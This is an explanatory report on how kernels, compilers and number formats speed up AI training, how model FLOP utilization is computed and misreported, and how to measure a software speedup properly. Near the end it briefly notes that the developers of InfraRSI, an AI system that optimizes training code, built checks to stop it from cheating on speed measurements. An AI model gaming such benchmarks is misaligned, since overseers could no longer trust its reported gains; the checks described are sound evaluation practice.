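# Estimating training-efficiency gains from kernel and compiler optimization

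## What kernels, compilers and number formats do in a training run

Kernel and compiler optimization means rewriting the low-level software beneath an AI model so that the same chips train it faster, without having to change the model or its training data. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's H100. They spend much of a training run fetching numbers from memory, exchanging results with other chips, or sitting idle rather than doing arithmetic, and better software recovers part of that time.

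The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction, which *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts as two FLOP because chip makers usually do. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s means FLOP per second, and a chip's peak throughput is the highest FLOP/s its maker says it can reach in a given number format. For the H100, that is 989.5 trillion FLOP/s (989.5 TFLOP/s) in BF16, a 16-bit format. Large training runs typically reach only 30–50% of peak, according to Epoch AI's documentation.

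### One training step

A language model is a stack of layers, each consisting mostly of large matrices of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeats the same step many times. In each step, the chips run a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), through the layers to predict each next token. This forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every parameter, which indicates how a small change in that parameter would alter the prediction error. It takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the two passes together take roughly six operations per parameter per token. Finally, a rule called the optimizer uses the gradients to compute new parameter values.

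Training a large model takes more memory than one chip has. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on its training software, puts the memory for a model with 405 billion parameters at about 12,865 GB. That includes the parameters, the gradients, the optimizer state and the activations, which are intermediate results the forward pass saves for the backward pass. An H100 has 80 GB, so holding all of this would take at least 161 of them.

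Meta trained a model of this size, Llama 3 405B, on up to 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how its engineers divided the work. Eight chips in one server shared the matrices of each layer (tensor parallelism). Sixteen such groups split the layers and passed results from one group to the next (pipeline parallelism). Meta ran 128 copies of this arrangement, for a total of 16,384 chips. Each copy read different text, and all of them combined their gradients at the end of the step (data parallelism). Each of these divisions adds communication between chips.

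### Where the time goes

Nearly all the useful arithmetic in a training run is matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's engineers found that it took about 70% of execution time in Llama 3 405B and under 50% in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small sub-networks. Even matrix multiplication runs below peak speed, because small matrices leave part of the chip unused.

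Memory traffic takes up much of the remainder. On the A100, the H100's predecessor, the main memory delivers 1.5 to 2.0 terabytes per second. Memory next to the arithmetic units delivers around 19 terabytes per second but holds only 192 KB for each of the chip's 108 processors. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 312 TFLOP/s in BF16, so a calculation has to perform some 150 to 200 operations for every byte it fetches from main memory to keep the arithmetic units busy. Multiplying two large matrices easily exceeds that ratio, because each number is used in thousands of operations. Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers performs only one operation for every six bytes moved, so faster arithmetic would not speed it up. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, call the first kind of work compute-bound and the second memory-bound.

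A kernel is a program that runs one operation, or several merged ones, on the chip. An ordinary processor in the same server has to launch each kernel, which takes several microseconds. This hardly matters with long kernels, since the processor can queue the next one in time, but with thousands of short ones the GPU finishes before the next one is ready and sits idle. When NVIDIA's engineers used CUDA Graphs, which records a sequence of kernels once and replays it with a single command, DeepSeek-V3 trained 10% faster on GB200 chips. The problem grows as chips improve, because accelerators have gained speed much faster than the processors that launch their kernels.

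Chips also spend time communicating and waiting for one another. Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*, profiled the stage of Llama 3's training that used very long texts, in which 16 chips shared each sequence. Communication that did not overlap with computation took 7.64% of the elapsed time. About two-thirds of this was spent waiting for the slowest chip in the group rather than transferring data. Documents of different lengths made the work uneven, and the slowest chip computed for 1.44 times as long as the fastest. Communication can take a far larger share of the time in mixture-of-experts models, because tokens must travel to whichever chip holds their sub-network and back. Without optimization, that exchange can take up to 60% of training time in designs like DeepSeek-V3's.

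Pipeline parallelism has its own kind of idleness. The last group of layers has nothing to do until the first batch of text reaches it, and the first group has nothing to do while the final gradients are still on their way back. Engineers call these gaps bubbles. They shrink them by cutting each batch into *M* micro-batches and giving each of the *P* stages *V* separate pieces of the model, which makes the ratio of idle time to computing time

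(*P* − 1) / (*V* × *M*).

With 16 stages, eight pieces each and 16 micro-batches, the ratio is 15/128, or about 12%. Doubling the number of micro-batches halves it. Chu and colleagues report 12% and 5% for those two batch sizes in Llama 3. The ratio rises when a fixed batch is spread over more copies of the model, because each copy gets fewer micro-batches. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384 with the same total batch, utilization fell from 43% to 41%.

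*MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool for machine-learning systems, gives a rough split between losses from the cluster and losses inside each chip. It reproduces Llama 3's utilization as 39.1% by multiplying 0.42 for general system efficiency by about 0.93 for bubbles and communication. By this estimate, the cluster reduces utilization by only 7%, and most of the shortfall lies elsewhere, where kernels and compilers can help most. But the 0.42 is a chosen input, so the split is suggestive at best, and it would look quite different for an untuned mixture-of-experts model.

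### Hand-written kernels and FlashAttention

An engineer who writes a kernel by hand can choose which numbers sit in fast memory, when they arrive, and how the chip's processors divide the job, all of which standard software libraries leave fixed. The usual technique is fusion. If three simple operations on the same list of numbers run as separate kernels, the chip reads the list from main memory and writes it back three times. A fused kernel applies all three operations with one read and one write.

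FlashAttention, which Tri Dao, Daniel Fu and three co-authors published in 2022, is the best-known example. Attention is the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other. For a sequence of *n* tokens, it computes an *n* × *n* table of scores, turns each row into weights that add up to one (the softmax), and uses the weights to average information from the tokens. Standard software writes the whole table to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the result, and reads that back for the averaging. In GPT-2 medium, with 1,024 tokens per sequence, 16 parallel attention heads and a batch of 64 sequences, the tables for one attention layer have over a billion entries in total, or about 2.1 GB in a 16-bit format.

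The obvious remedy is to process the table in small blocks that fit in fast memory. Softmax stands in the way, because each weight depends on the sum over its entire row. Dao and colleagues get around this by keeping two running figures for each row, the largest score so far (*m*) and the sum of exponentials measured relative to it (*ℓ*). If the blocks so far gave *m*₁ and *ℓ*₁, and the next block gives *m*₂ and *ℓ*₂, then the combined figures are

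*m* = max(*m*₁, *m*₂) and *ℓ* = e^(*m*₁ − *m*) *ℓ*₁ + e^(*m*₂ − *m*) *ℓ*₂.

The kernel rescales its partial output by the same factors and moves to the next block. After the last block, the output equals that of standard attention, apart from rounding. The kernel never writes the full table to main memory, so it recomputes the table block by block for the backward pass.

That second computation means FlashAttention performs more arithmetic than the method it replaces. On an A100, for the forward and backward passes together, the measurements were:

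| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Running time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

So 13% more operations took less than a fifth of the time, mostly because of the reduced memory traffic. At the A100's bandwidth, moving 40.3 GB takes 20 to 27 milliseconds by itself, and moving 4.4 GB takes two or three. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, points out that with FlashAttention both the arithmetic and the memory traffic still grow with the square of the sequence length, but with a much smaller constant on the traffic.

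### Compilers and number formats

A compiler turns a model's code into kernels and determines which operations to merge and in what order to run them. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design* (Makin and Maliakkal, 2025) names Google's XLA and OpenAI's Triton as the main examples. XLA merges operations automatically across a whole model. Triton also lets engineers write custom fused kernels. Like hand-written fusion, compiler fusion reduces memory traffic and kernel launches, but it reaches the many minor operations that nobody would bother to tune by hand. Training has to save many intermediate values for the backward pass, which limits how much traffic simple merging can avoid. A compiler that only merges neighbouring operations would also not produce FlashAttention, which depends on rearranging the softmax calculation.

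A lower-precision format uses fewer bits for each number. BF16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and NVFP4 uses 4. Halving the bits halves the memory each number takes up and the data traffic it creates. On chips with circuits for the format, it also doubles peak throughput, which reaches 1,979 TFLOP/s for FP8 on the H100. Lower precision makes rounding coarser, so engineers keep the sensitive steps in more precise formats. Meta, for example, ran Llama 3's main calculations in BF16 but added up gradients in 32 bits. Converting between formats also takes extra kernels. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that FP8 speeds up large mixture-of-experts training by about 10–25% end to end, far less than the doubling in peak throughput. Changing the format also alters the numbers the model learns from far more than reordering a kernel's operations does, so engineers have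 to check that the resulting model is as good.

### Chips, time, peak and utilization

One identity ties all this together. The European Commission (2025) gives it in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* as a way for developers to estimate training compute from their hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *L* the duration in seconds, *H* the peak throughput of one chip, and *U* the utilization, the average share of that peak which the run achieves. (How to count the operations behind *U* takes some care, as FlashAttention's recomputation suggests.)

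Kernels, compilers, and better schedules for communication and pipelines raise *U*. A lower-precision format raises *H* but usually lowers *U*. If FP8 doubles the peak and the run gets 10–25% faster, utilization against the new peak is only 55–63% of what it was against the old one. Buying more chips raises *N*. These changes reduce *L* but leave *C* the same for a given model and dataset, because *C* is six operations per parameter per token regardless of speed.

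Llama 3 405B makes a convenient example. Six operations, times 405 billion parameters, times 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On 16,384 H100s at 989.5 TFLOP/s and 41% utilization, the duration is

3.8 × 10²⁵ / (16,384 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.41) ≈ 5.7 million seconds,

or about 66 days. At 54% utilization the same division gives about 50 days. Chip-hours fall from 26.0 million to 19.8 million, and at a fixed price per chip-hour the bill falls by the same 24%. The operation count does not move.

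Both durations are idealized. The formula leaves out interruptions, and Meta used fewer chips for part of the run and reached only 38% in the long-text stage. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) reports the 54% for GPT-3 175B, an older and smaller model, on H100s with December 2024 software, so Meta could not necessarily have reached it on 16,384 chips.

A developer with faster software could also keep the same chips busy for the full 66 days instead of finishing early. At 54% utilization, the chips would perform 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a larger model or more data. In that case, the software gain would increase training compute by about a third.

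## Measuring how much of a chip's speed a training run uses

The 41% in the Llama 3 calculation is a model FLOP utilization (MFU), the usual measure of how well a training run uses its chips. Google researchers introduced the metric in 2022 in their paper on PaLM, a large language model. MFU takes the operations per second that the model mathematically requires and divides them by peak throughput:

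MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

To estimate how much of a chip's speed a training run uses, engineers measure only the tokens per second. They calculate the FLOP per token and choose a peak speed from the chip maker's specifications. Two teams that measure the same speed for the same run can therefore publish percentages that differ by a factor of two or more.

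### A worked example

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, timed a model of GPT-3's size, with 175 billion parameters, on 64 A100 chips. Each training step processed 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens and took 13.75 seconds. The MFU follows in four steps:

1. The run processed 64 × 2,048 / 13.75 ≈ 9,530 tokens per second, or 149 per chip.
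2. Each token required about 1.08 trillion FLOP.
3. Each chip therefore performed about 161 trillion useful operations per second (161 TFLOP/s).
4. The A100's BF16 peak is 312 TFLOP/s, so the MFU was 51.5%.

Korthikanti and colleagues report 51.4%, because they did not round the parameter count.

The calculation starts with a representative time for one training step. NVIDIA's instructions for benchmarking Llama 3.1 405B take this from the last of 50 steps, because the early step times fluctuate widely. The resulting figure applies to a run that has warmed up and has not crashed.

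### Counting the operations per token

Most of the work is in the second step. The starting point is the familiar six operations per parameter per token. Four of them belong to the backward pass, which needs two matrix multiplications where the forward pass needs one: one to find the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs, and one to find the gradient for the weights themselves. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens (*N* was the number of chips in the earlier formula), training compute is

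*C* = 6*ND*.

The figure of six operations per parameter applies when training updates every parameter. If a developer freezes some of them, training skips their weight-gradient multiplication and requires four operations for each, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission.

The formula also leaves out the attention scores, which come from multiplying tokens' vectors with one another rather than with parameters. In a layer of width *h*, with *s* tokens per sequence, computing the scores takes 2*sh* operations per token and the weighted averaging takes another 2*sh*. The backward pass doubles this as well, so the sum for both passes is 12*sh* per layer. For a model with *L* layers,

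FLOP per token = 6*N* + 12*Lhs*.

This is PaLM's formula, as given in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). A standard layer has about 12*h*² parameters, so attention increases the total by a fraction of roughly *s* / 6*h*. For the GPT-3-sized model that is 2,048 / (6 × 12,288), or 2.8%. Attention's share is much larger in narrow models. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which describes training software developed with AI, counts every operator separately and finds that attention makes up 18.8% of the operations in a 0.5-billion-parameter model at 4,096 tokens. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for the coefficient in 6*ND*.

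PaLM's attention term is too high for most language models, because each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. Almost half of the table of token pairs is unused, and kernels such as FlashAttention can skip it. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a training system for Huawei's Ascend chips, therefore counts *s*(*s* + 1)/2 pairs for a sequence of *s* tokens instead of *s*².

For mixture-of-experts models, *N* has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those that each token uses. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters out of 685 billion. Using the total would give a utilization above 600%.

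DeepSeek-V3 also shows how much MFU can depend on how attention is counted. The model trained on 273 billion tokens per day on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips. Its MFU was 43.7% counting the whole attention matrix and 38.9% counting only the half in use. Counting six operations per active parameter per token and leaving out attention gives 34.6% for the same throughput.

For Llama 3.1 405B the correction is smaller. Erben and colleagues put its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ by a detailed one, a difference of 6–7%. The model's dimensions explain most of the difference. It has 126 layers of width 16,384, so attention (counting half the table) adds about 4% at 8,192 tokens per sequence but 67% at 131,072. About 5% of training used the longer sequences, so the weighted average is 7%. Erben and colleagues recommend the simple formula for most purposes, but not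 if developers start training mainly on sequences of 100,000 tokens or more.

### Recomputation and HFU

Chips often perform more operations than the model requires. If the activations do not fit in memory, engineers discard them and recompute them for the backward pass. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to about eight. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes the two extra operations, unlike model FLOP utilization (MFU).

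Korthikanti and colleagues ran their GPT-3-sized model both with full recomputation and with a selective method that repeats only the attention calculations, which take up a lot of memory but few operations. The selective version also split more of the activations across chips. They published both step times, along with the utilization of the selective version. The utilization of the full version follows from its step time and the ratio of eight operations to six:

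| | Full recomputation | Selective recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per step | 18.13 | 13.75 |
| MFU | 39.0% | 51.4% |
| HFU | about 52% | 52.8% |

Throughput rose by 32%, and MFU rose by the same proportion. HFU barely changed because the chips were about equally busy in both versions, but with full recomputation, a quarter of their work was repeated calculation. MFU is therefore the better measure for estimating a software speedup. HFU is more useful to an engineer checking whether the kernels themselves are slow.

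Published figures sometimes confuse MFU with HFU. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at NVIDIA that trained a video model on 256 GB200 chips. The run's reported MFU was 26%, while hardware counters indicated 34%. The counting formula had left out recomputation, and including it raised the reported figure to 33%. The paper treats this as a correction, but by the definitions above, 26% was the run's MFU and 33% is its HFU.

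Benchmarks of single kernels can also count repeated work. *FlashAttention-3* (2024) counts 2.5 times as many operations for the backward pass of attention as for the forward pass, because the forward kernel performs two matrix multiplications and the backward kernel performs five, one of which repeats a multiplication from the forward pass. The MFU convention would exclude the repeated multiplication and count only twice as many operations. A kernel's published utilization is therefore closer to an HFU, and comparing it directly with a run's MFU overstates the kernel's relative efficiency.

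### Choosing the peak

A chip's peak throughput is the product of its processors, the operations each can perform per clock cycle, and the clock speed. For the H100 in BF16, Pedersen and colleagues calculate

132 × 4,096 × 1.83 × 10⁹ = 989.4 TFLOP/s,

which matches NVIDIA's specification. Other formats have other peaks. The GB200's is 2,500 TFLOP/s in BF16, twice that in FP8 and four times that in NVFP4.

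Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model of the Llama 3 family in BF16 and in MXFP4, another 4-bit format, on the same type of chip. Hu reports 86.3% "BF16 MFU" for the 4-bit version, which corresponds to about 58 billion FLOP per token and a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s. The other percentages follow from the throughputs:

| Training format | Tokens per second per chip | MFU against BF16 peak | MFU against 4-bit peak |
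|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 43.6% | – |
| MXFP4 | 37,200 | 86.3% | 21.6% |

The same 4-bit run has an MFU of 86.3% measured against the chip's BF16 peak, or 21.6% measured against its 4-bit peak. The first figure is proportional to speed, which makes it convenient for comparing formats, but it could exceed 100% with better kernels because it isn't a share of what the chip can do in 4-bit arithmetic. The second shows how far the run is from the 4-bit peak. It somewhat understates how well the run did, because Hu kept the model's output layer in BF16, where the chip is four times slower.

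When a run mixes formats, Pedersen and colleagues use an effective peak:

*P*_eff = Σ *F*ᵢ / Σ (*F*ᵢ / *P*ᵢ),

where *F*ᵢ is the number of operations in format *i* and *P*ᵢ is the peak for that format. Suppose 80% of the operations have a peak of 10,000 TFLOP/s and the other 20% have a peak of 2,500. The effective peak is 6,250, well below the simple weighted average of 8,500, because at full speed the slower fifth of the operations takes half the time.

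There is no settled convention for which peak throughput to use when calculating MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) divides by the peak for whichever format the run uses, while *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, always divides by the BF16 peak. Some logs omit the peak. For one of its experiments, *HyperParallel-FSDP* inferred a peak of about 353 TFLOP/s per chip from the TFLOP/s and MFU in its own logs.

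Using the peak speed for sparse computation can double the denominator again. NVIDIA's chips can skip half of the multiplications if two of every four weights are zero, and specification sheets often give the resulting peak. Ordinary training does not use this feature, so its utilization should be measured against the dense peak. Llama 3's 41% would fall to about 20% if measured against the H100's sparse BF16 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s. The H100's dense FP8 peak is also 1,979 TFLOP/s, so readers can't tell from the number alone which peak a report used.

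Power limits also affect the utilization figure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, calculates utilization against 2,250 TFLOP/s, the dense BF16 peak of the B300 Max-Q, a variant with a lower power limit. Beam's pretraining reached 21% of that peak. The same throughput would be 18.9% of the GB200's 2,500 TFLOP/s.

A chip may be unable to reach even the correct peak. Pedersen and colleagues ran large BF16 matrix multiplications continuously on an H100 and found that power and heat management lowered its clock to an average of 1.35 GHz. At that speed the chip can reach at most 74% of its rated peak, however good the kernel is.

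### Steady speed, restarts and the whole run

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active per token. Reflection pretrained it on 6,144 GB300 chips. Its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) was 21% in steady state and averaged 18% over all the steps that the chips executed. The gap comes mostly from restarts. The run restarted 103 times, and it took a median of 34 minutes after a restart to return to 90% of its normal MFU and 50 minutes to reach 95%. In 19 cases, it crashed again before MFU had recovered.

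Neither figure includes the time when no training took place. Reflection accounts for this time by reporting goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on steps that remain part of the final model. Goodput falls when engineers detect a failure, reschedule the job, reload a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state), or repeat steps since the last checkpoint. Beam's goodput was 77% overall and 92.3% in the last part of the run, after infrastructure fixes. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14%.

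The run's totals provide a check on this. At six operations per active parameter per token, training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens took 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining lasted 21.9 days, but the cluster spent 1.7 of those on other work. In the remaining 20.2 days, 6,144 chips at 2,250 TFLOP/s could have performed 2.41 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run used 13.8% of that capacity, which agrees well with the product. Over all 21.9 days, the figure is 12.8%.

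The 21% figure is best for judging the kernels and the parallelism. The 13–14% figure is better for inferring Beam's training compute from its chips and dates, because using 21% would make the estimate about 50% too high.

Reflection also states its counting rules. It counts six operations per active parameter, including the output layer but not the input embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors), and excludes both attention and recomputation. Excluding attention made little difference in pretraining, where it was only about 2% of the operations because tokens attended only to others in the same document. It matters more in the later stages, where Beam trained on longer texts. MFU there was 13.7% with sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Attention takes a growing share of the work as documents get longer, so part of this decline probably comes from the counting rule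 rather than slower execution.

The time basis can change without anyone noticing. For Google's TPU chips, for example, *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides the operations by the time spent on recorded events that contain such operations, which excludes idle time between those events. The result is therefore higher than an MFU calculated over elapsed time.

### Utilization in recent reports

The table below lists figures from 2025 and 2026. The percentages for the Megatron Core benchmarks are calculated from the 368 and 1,048 TFLOP/s per chip that NVIDIA reports for DeepSeek-V3.

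| Run | Chips | Utilization | Operations counted | Peak per chip (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, pretraining (Reflection) | 6,144 GB300 | 21% steady, 18% average | 6 per active parameter, no attention | 2,250 (BF16) |
| DeepSeek-V3, training | 2,048 H800 | 43.7% or 38.9% | Whole or half attention table | 989 (BF16) |
| DeepSeek-V3, Megatron Core benchmark | H100 | 37% | NVIDIA's own count | 989 (BF16) |
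| DeepSeek-V3, Megatron Core benchmark | GB200 | 42% | NVIDIA's own count | 2,500 (BF16) |
| Llama-type 8B model in MXFP4 (Hu) | GB200 | 86.3% | Includes attention | 2,500 (BF16) |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | B200 | 65% | Not stated | About 2,240 (implied) |
| Mean of 608 jobs at NVIDIA (Pedersen and colleagues) | 8 to 5,888 H100 | 25.1% | Training software's own count | 989 (BF16) |

The 65% figure is the least reliable entry. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of mixture-of-experts models, reports that training its large model took 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP and that the same chips could have done 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP at full utilization. The ratio is 65%, above the 20–60% that Erben and colleagues describe as typical. The developers measured utilization while training a smaller model and applied it to the large one, and they do not specify whether they measured MFU or another kind of utilization.

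The percentages in the table are not directly comparable. Hu's 86.3% divides the speed of a 4-bit run by the chip's 16-bit peak. NVIDIA ran the H100 benchmark in FP8, so its 37% would be about 19% if measured against the FP8 peak. The benchmarks also forced tokens to spread evenly over the experts, which real training can't guarantee. Beam's 18% includes the slow recovery after every crash. The mean over NVIDIA's internal jobs is probably the best indication of what ordinary research runs achieve, and it is well below the 35–50% that Pedersen and colleagues call healthy.

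### How MFU can mislead

As with FP8, MFU can fall while training gets faster. Hu's switch to MXFP4 almost doubled tokens per second but halved MFU, measured against each format's own peak. MFU can also rise when training gets no faster, as it did during an NVIDIA pretraining run on 6,144 GB200 chips. Engineers switched several times from a mixture of NVFP4, FP8 and BF16 to BF16 alone while they looked for bugs. Operations per second stayed roughly constant but the effective peak was lower, so the reported MFU went up, which an outsider who saw only the MFU would have mistaken for a software improvement.

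MFU can also mislead when used to compare models. In Korthikanti and colleagues' tests, a model with 22 billion parameters reached 41.5% MFU and one with a trillion reached 56.3%, mostly because larger matrices keep the chip busier. The smaller model processed about 930 tokens per second per chip and the larger one about 29. An engineer can infer from the difference in MFU that the smaller model has more room for optimization, but the difference is a poor reason to train the larger model.

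Sometimes the operation count is wrong. Pedersen and colleagues found a job training a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 288 chips, whose reported MFU of 54.3% appeared to place it among the best at NVIDIA. The model compressed each token's vector from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the training software counted operations as though the experts worked at full width. With the correct count, MFU was 18.5%. In another case, the software treated every layer of a hybrid model as attention plus a dense layer and reported an MFU of 24.5%, while the hardware counters gave 15.6%.

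Those counters record the fraction of clock cycles in which a chip's matrix units are active. Multiplying this fraction by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed gives an estimate of utilization that requires no knowledge of the model. In tests on single matrix multiplications, the estimate was typically within a few percentage points of the true value. Across the 608 jobs, its correlation with reported MFU was 0.53, which rose to 0.78 after the researchers removed 82 jobs with known counting errors. The estimate cannot replace MFU because it includes recomputation and operations on the zeros that kernels add to pad matrices of awkward sizes, which makes it closer to HFU.

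A more basic limitation is that nothing in the formula depends on whether the operations improved the model. A team could raise MFU by choosing wider layers that suit the chip but learn less from each operation, or by training on useless data. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) deals with this by comparing training runs on 64 chips by loss, the model's prediction error, at equal hardware cost:

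hardware cost = model FLOP / (MFU × goodput).

One design had 84% of the best MFU in the group and another had 69%, so the first could perform 1.2 times as many operations in the same hardware time. The second would still be the better choice if it reached the same loss with at least 18% fewer operations. Checking this requires the loss curves.

### What a comparable figure requires

For a reader to compare one MFU with another, a report has to give:

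- tokens per second per chip, with the number of chips and the sequence length;
- the formula for FLOP per token, including which parameters it counts, how much of the attention table, and whether it includes recomputation;
- the peak in TFLOP/s, with its number format, the exact chip variant, and whether it is the dense or the sparse value;
- the period the figure covers, and goodput if that period leaves out interruptions.

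Tokens per second per chip is the most valuable of these, because a reader who also knows the model's dimensions can calculate MFU under any convention. Dividing 21% of 2,250 TFLOP/s by 140 billion FLOP per token gives Beam's figure, about 3,400 tokens per second per chip. Another team training the same model could compare its own speed with that directly.

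## Measuring the gain from a single optimization

Tokens per second per chip also measures the gain from a software change. The software speedup is its value after the change divided by its value before, with the same model on the same chips. This is usually far smaller than the speedup of the rewritten kernel, because that kernel takes up only part of each training step.

### Amdahl's law

Let *f* be the share of a step's time that a kernel takes before the change, and *s* the factor by which the kernel gets faster. The rest of the step takes as long as before, so the new step takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of the old time, and training speeds up by a factor of

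*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument about parallel processors in 1967. If attention takes 2 seconds of a 10-second step and a new kernel halves that time, the step takes 9 seconds and throughput rises by 11%. Even an infinitely fast attention kernel would leave 8 seconds, so no attention kernel could raise throughput by more than 25%. The table gives the training speedup for other combinations.

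| Kernel's share of the step | Kernel 1.23× as fast | 2× as fast | 5× as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01× | 1.03× | 1.04× | 1.05× |
| 20% | 1.04× | 1.11× | 1.19× | 1.25× |
| 50% | 1.10× | 1.33× | 1.67× | 2.00× |

Google's work on its Gemini models is close to the top-left cell. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models write programs, automated tests score them, and the best programs are the starting point for the next round. Engineers applied it to a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini. Chips multiply large matrices in tiles that fit into fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the tiles without changing the arithmetic. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

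These two figures imply the kernel's share of the step. Training time falls by *f* × (1 − 1/*s*), and 1 − 1/1.23 is 0.187, so

*f* = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 5.3%.

If "23% faster" means that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, the kernel's share of training time is 4.3%. The rounding of the 1% matters more, because the unrounded figure could be anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5%, which puts the share between 2.7% and 8.0%. The best single estimate is about 5%, which means that even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only 5% of the training time. Small savings are still worthwhile at this scale, since 1% of the 26.0 million chip-hours calculated earlier for Llama 3 405B is 260,000 chip-hours.

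It is easy to mistakenly use a kernel's share of compute time in the formula instead of its share of total device time. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, profiles the training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. One kernel, the backward pass of the model's sparse attention, took 16.9% of the time spent in compute kernels. But communication took 52.2% of total device time, so the kernel's share of that total was about 8%. Doubling the kernel's speed would therefore raise throughput by about 4%, not the 9% calculated from the 16.9% share.

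Amdahl's law also assumes that the parts of a step run one after another. If a kernel runs at the same time as a longer data transfer, speeding up the kernel saves no time, because the chip still has to wait for the transfer. The gain can also be larger than the law predicts. A fused kernel that stores fewer intermediate results may free enough memory for engineers to turn off recomputation, which shortens other parts of the step. The law therefore gives a quick estimate of the possible gain, but measuring the actual gain requires a timed training run.

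Jin, Jiang and colleagues at ByteDance (2025), in *MegaScale-MoE*, measured the gain for both individual operations and full training steps. They merged communication with the neighbouring matrix operations, so that a chip can start on the data that has already arrived. Across six mixture-of-experts models, the merged operations in the forward pass ran 1.2 to 4.7 times as fast as the separate ones. Training steps became 7.1–12.9% shorter, which corresponds to 8–15% more throughput.

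### A sound procedure

Many optimizations add only a few percent, so careless timing can hide a real gain or produce a false one. *Command Once, and Self-Evolve* (Tian, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the stricter procedures. The researchers built InfraRSI, an AI system that speeds up training code, and designed some of their checks to stop it from cheating.

The model, data, sequence length, number of tokens per optimizer update and chips all have to stay the same. A larger batch makes almost any system look faster because it shrinks the pipeline bubbles. InfraRSI also fixes the optimizer and the permitted number formats.

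A fair comparison requires tuning the baseline as well as the new system. When Jin and colleagues compared their system with Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open-source training software, they used the same batch size and chose the best parallelism settings for each. If they had left Megatron-LM at its default settings, part of the measured gain would have come from tuning that anyone could have done.

**Measurements should exclude the warm-up.** Early steps are slow because the software is still compiling kernels and reserving memory. Tian and colleagues time updates 11 to 30. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) gives the median over steps 50 to 100 of each run. Leaving out compilation hardly matters for a long run, because ten minutes of compilation is about 0.01% of a 66-day run, although each restart may add another ten minutes.

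Detecting a small gain requires repeated runs because timings are noisy. Tian and colleagues found noise of 0.04–0.10% between paired timings on dedicated machines, but more than 6% on shared machines. With 6% noise, an engineer would need about 144 independent pairs of runs to bring two standard errors down to 1%, so a gain the size of AlphaEvolve's would be practically undetectable. InfraRSI estimates the noise before it starts, then re-runs its best candidates and the original back to back on the same chips. It accepts a candidate only if the gain exceeds about twice the noise.

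**The measurement should include a check of the loss curve.** A mathematically equivalent kernel should change the model only through rounding, but bugs are common. InfraRSI's developers re-examined 1,212 stored runs and rejected 400, including 39 that only the checks on losses and gradients caught. Their experiments allowed a 3% difference in average loss by default. That tolerance can catch a badly broken kernel, but a test of a few dozen updates can't show whether a small error would build up over a long run.

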